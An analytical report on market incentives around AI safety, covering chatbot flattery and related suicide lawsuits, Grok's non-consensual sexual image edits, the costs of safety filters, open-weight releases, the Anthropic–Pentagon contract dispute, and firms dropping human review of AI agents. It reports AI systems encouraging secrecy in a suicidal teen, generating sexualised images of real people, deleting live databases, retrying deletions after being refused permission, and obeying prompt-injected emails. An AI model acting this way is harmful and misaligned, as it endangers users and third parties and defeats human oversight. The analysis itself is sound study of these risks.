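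Developers have an even stronger reason to avoid flattery when they sell to businesses. If a model approves a faulty program because the programmer seems proud of it, the program fails and the employer pays for the repair. A large customer can test several models on its own work before signing a contract. When buyers can check results this way, a developer whose model flatters users loses sales.

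Nobody can run such a check on advice about whether to leave a husband or confront a sister. Even in business, a manager may choose a model by asking staff which one they like. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails, so a manager who read only those would have no reason to overrule staff who preferred the more flattering model.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. They are still valuable to OpenAI because some will subscribe later and because a large audience impresses investors. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads with some users, which gives it a more direct reason to want longer and more frequent visits. A developer can also sell a blunt model to businesses and give the public a warm one, so business customers' preferences do little to protect a teenager with a free account.

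### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. They allege that the company had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

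On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and acknowledged that its protections could "degrade" in long conversations. In court that November, it denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Raine died two weeks before the April update, so that update can't have contributed to his death. If flattery did, it came from earlier versions of GPT-4o, which drew far fewer complaints.

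In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases that the request discussed. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

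Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another in federal court concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026). His ruling, like the order in February, settled how the courts would handle the cases, not whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

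Many more lawsuits followed in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, but they also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Texas also sued, calling the chatbot addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed new private suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. That suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering.

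The public record supports a weaker claim than these lawsuits make. OpenAI tracked return visits and released the version that people returned to most, despite some employees' doubts. This doesn't show that it wanted anyone to become dependent. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If internal documents support her account, courts could find the company negligent or reckless without proof that it intended to manipulate users.

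Counting cases can't show whether chatbots cause such deaths. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, and at the world's average suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000, about 72,000 people in a group that size would kill themselves every year anyway. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 1 percent, the change of about 720 deaths a year could easily go unnoticed. Transcripts of particular conversations are better evidence, and the lawsuits may make more of them public.

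### Pictures of people who never agreed

Approval scores record what the user thinks of the result. They leave out everyone else the result affects, such as Suzanne Adams, or a woman whose photograph a stranger alters.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In August 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy" mode that allowed sexual content. In late December, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any picture posted on the site without asking the person in it. Many users asked Grok to put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

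The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these figures on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. The estimate includes images of invented people, because the group did not check which images began as real photographs. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Grok posted about 4.4 million images in total over those nine days, compared with roughly 300,000 in the nine days before.

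In February 2026 The Washington Post reported that Musk had been pressing staff to make Grok more popular and had championed a measure called "user active seconds". It also reported that xAI's safety team had two or three people for much of 2025. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok and that it refused illegal requests. The report makes a commercial motive plausible. But Google and OpenAI were also competing for users, and neither released a comparable public feature, so competition alone can't explain xAI's decision. Musk's dislike of restrictions probably mattered a great deal.

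On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public posts. This made offenders easier to identify, but it also made the disputed feature a reason to subscribe. Less than a week later, X said it would stop everyone from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even when they wrote that the person had not consented.

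Governments moved much faster than the courts had in the suicide cases. Within about two weeks of the feature's release, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations later in January. The images were public, so regulators could see the harm, while conversations with a chatbot usually stay private until a family finds them.

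### How late the market punished Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, became popular with teenagers soon after its launch in 2022. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters.

That August, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, part of which bought out investors. Setzer's mother did not sue until October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in November Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

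Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The bid, which a court still has to approve, is about 3 percent of the company's 2023 valuation.

The company did eventually go bankrupt, more than two and a half years after Setzer's death, though the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. It had also lost its founders, shut out many of its keenest users and faced competition from much larger chatbots. Any family that had not yet settled would have to claim alongside the company's other creditors, while the service is due to continue under its new owner. An investor who had foreseen all of this in 2023 could still have chosen to invest, because Google's deal paid investors two months before the first family sued.

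## When safeguards against misuse cost customers

Flattery can harm a chatbot's own users, some of whom notice and leave, but a safeguard against misuse mostly protects people who aren't customers, such as those an attacker might poison with a model's help. Customers pay for the computing the safeguard uses and put up with its mistakes, such as refusals of harmless requests. Because most of the benefit is an externality, a developer that charges more or refuses more than its rivals may get little in return.

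### What a filter costs

Many developers run classifiers alongside their main model. These separate programs read a conversation, estimate whether it concerns something forbidden, such as making a chemical weapon, and block the answer if so. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but refused many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An improved version needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. The accompanying research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations with Claude, or about 19 more refusals.

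How much a 23.7 percent increase in computing costs matters depends on the developer's profit margin. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $1 and spends 60 cents on computing. The filter adds 14 cents, which cuts the profit from 40 cents to 26. If competition pushes the price down to 70 cents, the developer loses 4 cents on every million tokens, while a rival with no filter earns 10.

Falling costs don't remove this disadvantage. If the computing needed for a given quality of answer became 90 percent cheaper every year, a developer with an overhead of 23.7 percent would reach its rivals' current costs in about five weeks. But its rivals' costs would fall just as fast, so it would still pay 23.7 percent more than they do for computing.

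Cheaper filters do help. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) quickly checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Its computing cost is a fortieth of that of a baseline classifier the researchers had built. That baseline was different from the 2025 system, so we can't get the new overhead by dividing the 2025 system's 23.7 percent by 40. But even if the baseline had doubled the cost of running the model, the new system would add only 2.5 percent, or 1.5 cents in the example.

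The new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. For a developer handling 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals, compared with roughly 38,000 extra refusals at the 2025 rate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the new system as more robust than the old one, so in this case the company did not have to weaken its protection to reduce refusals.

A filter with a low average refusal rate can still cause a serious problem for a few customers. Wrongful refusals fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security testers. If the filter refused 0.05 percent of all requests, and all of those came from virologists, who made one request in every 1,000, it would block half of what they asked.

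In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency to allow uses that suited its mission.

A developer can make such exceptions safely only if it knows who the customer is, and checking identities costs money too. Suppose 1,000 laboratories apply for wider access, each check costs $50, and 100 laboratories that would each have spent $2,000 a year give up because of the paperwork. The checks cost $50,000, but the lost sales cost $200,000 a year. A rival that doesn't check identities can win those sales.

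The cost of running filters is probably only a small part of why customers move to cheaper models. On OpenRouter in 2025, closed models cost about eight times as much as open-weight ones, and the filters' 2.5 percent overhead barely affects that gap. Refusals and identity checks may matter more, because customers can avoid both by downloading a model.

### Why companies give models away

A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up most of the revenue it could have earned from selling access, but it may earn more from something else. Suppose a cloud company spends $30 million on a model and publishes it. If 5,000 businesses each rent $20,000 worth of servers a year to run it, and the company keeps 40 percent as profit, it earns $40 million in the first year. A chipmaker can also gain, because free models increase demand for chips. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2024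 that publishing models did not undercut his company's revenue because selling access to them was not its business.

Free models also force down rivals' prices. A company funded by advertising can afford this, while a competitor that relies on subscriptions has less to spend on its next model. A developer that has fallen behind loses the least revenue by publishing its model, because few customers would have paid much for it. It also gains users and outside programmers who build tools around the model, and these may stay when it releases a better one.

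None of these calculations includes the cost of misuse. Classifiers and identity checks run on the developer's servers, so people who download the model don't get them. The downloaded model still has the refusals it learned in training, but anyone with the weights can alter it so that it stops refusing. A licence can forbid criminal uses, but the developer can't see who breaks it. Publishing a safer version doesn't remove the copies people already have.

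An open-weight release permanently reduces the value of other developers' safeguards, except where those safeguards cover abilities that only closed models have. The danger depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### What government testers found

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. When testers used a common method of getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 percent.

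That test is less informative about criminals who alter a model before using it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity. This is a better test for an open-weight model because it doesn't assume that users will leave the safeguards in place.

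Chinese models improved over the following months but stayed behind. In November 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's previous model. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,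 while the two best models did so in six and seven.

Another test used 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models achieved it 20 times on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the versions on sale would help a criminal. An attacker may find a weaker model more useful if the stronger ones refuse to help.

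### The case for openness

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The way Kimi K3 was hosted prevented UK AISI and CAISI from running all of their cyber tests on it, but testers don't have this problem once they can run the model themselves. Open weights also make it harder for a developer to hide a weakness, because outsiders could find it.

Defenders can also benefit from open-weight models. A small company can use one to look for flaws in its own software without sending private code to a supplier or having its requests blocked by a filter. But the same model helps attackers find those flaws, and defenders may need longer to fix them than attackers need to exploit them. A software maker might fix a flaw in a week, while a hospital might take months to install the fix.

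Openness also limits the power of a few developers, who could otherwise raise prices, cut off customers or decide what other people may use AI for. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately would end the contest for commercial leadership.

These arguments are convincing for models whose abilities criminals can already get elsewhere, but weaker for a model that could give many people a new way to kill. A developer can still publish a closed model later, so it makes sense to restrict access at first while testers look for such dangerous abilities.

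### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over who decides what a model may be used for. The department was one of Anthropic's largest potential customers. Except where noted, the district court in San Francisco took the following facts as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or block a forbidden use.

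In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible, which is a concern about misuse. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about accidents, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough.

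On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Rules that apply to every company usually protect careful ones from being undercut, but this one required every supplier to give up its own restrictions on use to do business with the department.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and told them that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke a law that could force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

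On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic feared the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A $3 billion loss would be 30 times what the agreement could bring in each year.

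An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can only buy elsewhere. The government also tried to take away the supplier's other customers, so this case is a poor measure of normal market pressure. It does show how much business a supplier can risk by keeping a safeguard that a powerful buyer opposes.

### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The agreement permits use "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. But OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud systems and says its classifiers let it check whether the military crosses its red lines. These are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the deal had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including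 Anthropic's, and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Yet in one respect they look stronger than Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept a technical means of detecting forbidden uses. The weakness is in the contract. If a use is lawful but crosses a red line, the two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI may block it. The Decoder reported that critics focused on this wording, and that nobody could explain why the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic. OpenAI later amended the contract so that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

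On May 1 the department announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the department added Oracle hours later. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", according to DW. Anthropic's refusal achieved little by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent, because the department had many other suppliers. The public argument may have achieved more, since criticism led OpenAI to tighten its contract.

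Anthropic's refusal also won it customers. Its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and a commentator quoted in a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) suggested that the lost $200 million might be the best marketing money in Silicon Valley. Some consumers evidently reward a company for keeping its safeguards. But they knew about these two safeguards because the dispute was front-page news, whereas a developer that quietly loosens a filter seldom attracts attention.

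### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency request by Anthropic | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Central reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department could reasonably doubt that Claude would be reliable in operations |

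In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department could choose another supplier but could not retaliate against Anthropic for its public statements. She pointed out that the day after the department formally declared the company a risk, a senior official had written "we are very close here" about a new contract. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Evidence in San Francisco showed that Anthropic cannot switch off or change a model once the military has it. A model could still refuse a request because of its training, as the public health agency had found with the commercial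 version. The department can test for this before it relies on a model, which weakens the argument for a ban.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

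The government's supporters have a reasonable point about who should decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier may decline the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. These are reasons to buy from another supplier or for Congress to set the limits, but they don't justify punishing a company that states its terms openly and offers to help the customer switch.

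### Holding back Mythos

During the dispute, Anthropic gave up sales for a safeguard. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The district court noted that national security customers got this help at no cost. Officials from the government that had called Anthropic a security risk were soon discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

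Anthropic could probably afford to restrict sales of Mythos because it was ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Customers who could not buy Mythos therefore had no equally good hacking model to buy from a rival, and Anthropic could keep selling its older models.

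Suppose the new model would bring in $500 million a month and the older ones bring in $400 million. If no rival has a comparable model, holding the new one back for two months costs the developer $200 million. If a rival has an equally good model and a fifth of the customers move to it for a year, the developer loses almost $1 billion more.

The restriction was also brief. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose harmless request looks suspicious will find a weaker answer less annoying than a refusal, so this kind of safeguard should lose fewer sales.

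Anthropic also gained publicity and better relations with parts of the government by holding Mythos back. A developer in second place would have had less to gain from such a decision and more to lose. If somebody had already published an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, holding Mythos back would have cost Anthropic sales without keeping that ability from attackers.

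## Why organisations that use AI remove human checks

After a developer releases a model, the organisations that adopt it decide how closely people supervise it. They can have an employee approve every action or check only a sample, or they can let the system run alone. As AI speeds up the work, the employee's check takes up a larger share of the total time.

Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change to a company's software and a colleague takes one hour to review it. A company that skips the review saves one hour in nine, so it gets 12.5 percent more done than a careful rival with the same staff. Then an AI tool cuts the writing to one hour. The review still takes an hour, which is now half of the total time, so the company that skips it gets twice as much done as its rival.

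Reviewers also have more problems to find. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, of 470 proposed software changes. Changes written with AI contained about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people. If AI also doubles the number of changes, reviewers face about 3.4 times as many problems.

A manager can weaken review without abolishing it. If a new target raises the number of changes from 40 a week to 240, a reviewer who used to spend an hour on each now has ten minutes, even though the company still reviews every change. Nolan reports that executives have heard AI companies describe enormous gains and want the same from their own engineers. They can count the changes shipped each week, but the resulting bugs and repairs appear later and are harder to trace.

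In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October memo to Amazon's programmers, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledged that the company had sometimes measured AI use by token counts, tool adoption or code changes. Terkowitz called these measures "deeply flawed" and warned that they could do harm if used as targets, but said they had so far correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation could break down once teams have to meet quotas.

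### Approving without reading

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It differs a little from the automation complacency of Uber's operator, in which a supervisor stops looking. A biased supervisor looks but accepts the wrong answer. A person who has to approve an AI agent's actions all day is at risk of both.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, long asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. At some point, 62 percent of users had either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

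Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their employer's database, since the test environment was artificial and mistakes had no consequences for the testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check.

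Even so, the figures help explain why people switch the requests off. Suppose a programmer answers 200 requests a day, each takes her ten seconds, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If she caught dangerous commands as often as the testers did, she would answer requests for about 20 hours for every dangerous command she stopped.

People may drop a check even if no manager or rival is pressing them. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer quoted by Nolan, let Claude Code make changes to a website from start to finish. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the tool to erase the live database, which held years of course data. He got the data back with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion, and he seems to have done so simply for convenience.

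The evidence on time pressure is thinner than the evidence on repetition. In the 2025 study *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the consequences worse. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

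### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful to a company as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the passengers. When the system fails, that person takes the blame for something they could barely control, and the technology keeps its good reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over without warning.

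The aftermath of Uber's crash in Tempe partly fits this description. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had left her alone in the car with little supervision.

Blaming the person closest to an error also weakens an organisation's incentive to keep a check that works. Imagine a hospital that gives a radiographer 20 seconds to confirm each scan an AI has cleared. If the hospital loses lawsuits and patients go elsewhere whenever a tumour is missed, it has a reason to give her more time. It no longer has that reason if the public and the courts blame her instead.

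IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. In the same article, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says that people asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly soon do it poorly. Amazon instead holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for its actions, even if they did not approve each one.

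Amazon's rule gives employees a good reason to think before they start an agent. But Brandwine also describes agents that keep trying to delete a database, looking for another way when told they lack permission. An engineer who answers for such an agent could be blamed for actions they had little control over.

### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, as The Decoder reported. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

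Amazon blamed the December interruption on a user's error in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and it denied there had been a second outage. Afterwards, it began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. A human check had evidently been missing, whether or not Kiro was at fault. But Amazon may never have required that check, so the incident doesn't show that it removed one.

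Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the causes of a series of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before managers met to discuss the document, which may have been done to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

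NDTV, drawing on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, gives figures for two of the outages. On March 2, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause. On March 5, the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone skipped the formal documentation and approval process for a change.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. If both accounts are right, AI played no part in the outage that lost over 50 times as many orders. That outage is good evidence that skipping a review is dangerous, but not that AI led anyone to skip it. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though there is no public evidence that this reduced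 reviewing.

Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's systems, responded by adding what he called "controlled friction". For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems had to get two people to review their work. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this in a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The denial is consistent with the 90-day review requirement, which applied to changes to critical systems whether or not engineers had used AI to write them.

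Amazon restored these checks quickly, probably because Amazon itself had lost orders. A company has less reason to restore checks when most of the harm falls on others.

### Adopting OpenClaw with its faults

OpenClaw, an AI agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, can act for people in their work chat, financial accounts and social media, according to *ClawdPwned*, a study of its add-ons. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a speech, "Every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia benefits when companies run agents, because agents need a lot of computing. Huang also said he understood the security concerns, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026), and Nvidia was offering companies software with stronger security controls.

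Some of those concerns were already public. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. OpenClaw would read a server's address from a web link and connect to it without asking the user, so an attacker only had to get someone to click the link. Malicious add-ons could also steal credit card numbers or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

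*ASTELD* (2026) reports that public trackers recorded more than 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's breakthrough. It also reports that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them, or 3 percent, through known flaws. Many of those copies may belong to hobbyists, so the figures don't show how many companies were exposed.

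*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on the software site GitHub, and matches the problems in them to 59 classes in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Most of these problems would be familiar to a security team, but an AI agent can also act on a weakness by itself. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent reads and follows them. A person who had to approve the agent's next step might notice the attack if they were still reading the requests.

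An employee who installs OpenClaw saves time immediately, while most of the harm from a break-in would fall on his employer and its customers. A company may also fear that its rivals will learn to use agents first. Curiosity probably explains much of the early enthusiasm, but there is some evidence of competitive pressure in China. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Chinese local governments competing to show their support for priority technologies, even as national agencies issued security advisories and users reported agents that deleted documents or disobeyed instructions.

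China's central authorities then told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some of the bans also covered personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Because the same rule applied to all the state banks, none of them had to worry that another state bank would gain an advantage by using the agent first.

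### Binance's own AI tool

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, in which the hackers held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

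Anyone who takes over an AI tool gets the access its owner gave it. If an exchange lets a tool read internal messages but not move money, a hijacker could only learn secrets. But if the tool also prepares transfers, and employees approve nearly all of them, the hijacker could steal funds by preparing a transfer that looks routine.

A cryptocurrency exchange that gives a tool more access to save staff time increases the risk of misuse. The Binance theft is an example of removing a human check only if the tool could do something that used to require a person's approval. A person might not have stopped the theft either, since the attackers were evidently good at deceiving people.

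### Machine speed in war

For an army, falling behind can mean losing a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed".

Work's argument is strongest for missile defence. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and an officer needs 30 to approve an interception, requiring approval rules out any defence. For other weapons, his position resembles the middle case in the release model of Choi and colleagues, in which each side waits if it expects the other to wait. But armies have trouble assuring each other that they will wait, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

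Organisations can also keep human approval while the pace of decisions rises. Newsweek reported that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. If fifty teams had divided the targets and worked around the clock, each team would have had about 72 minutes per target. Staff may have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, so the rate alone doesn't show that anyone was rushed.

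One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public can't tell what Maven contributed to the choice of target.

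Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, although the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon had just reached a crisis. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

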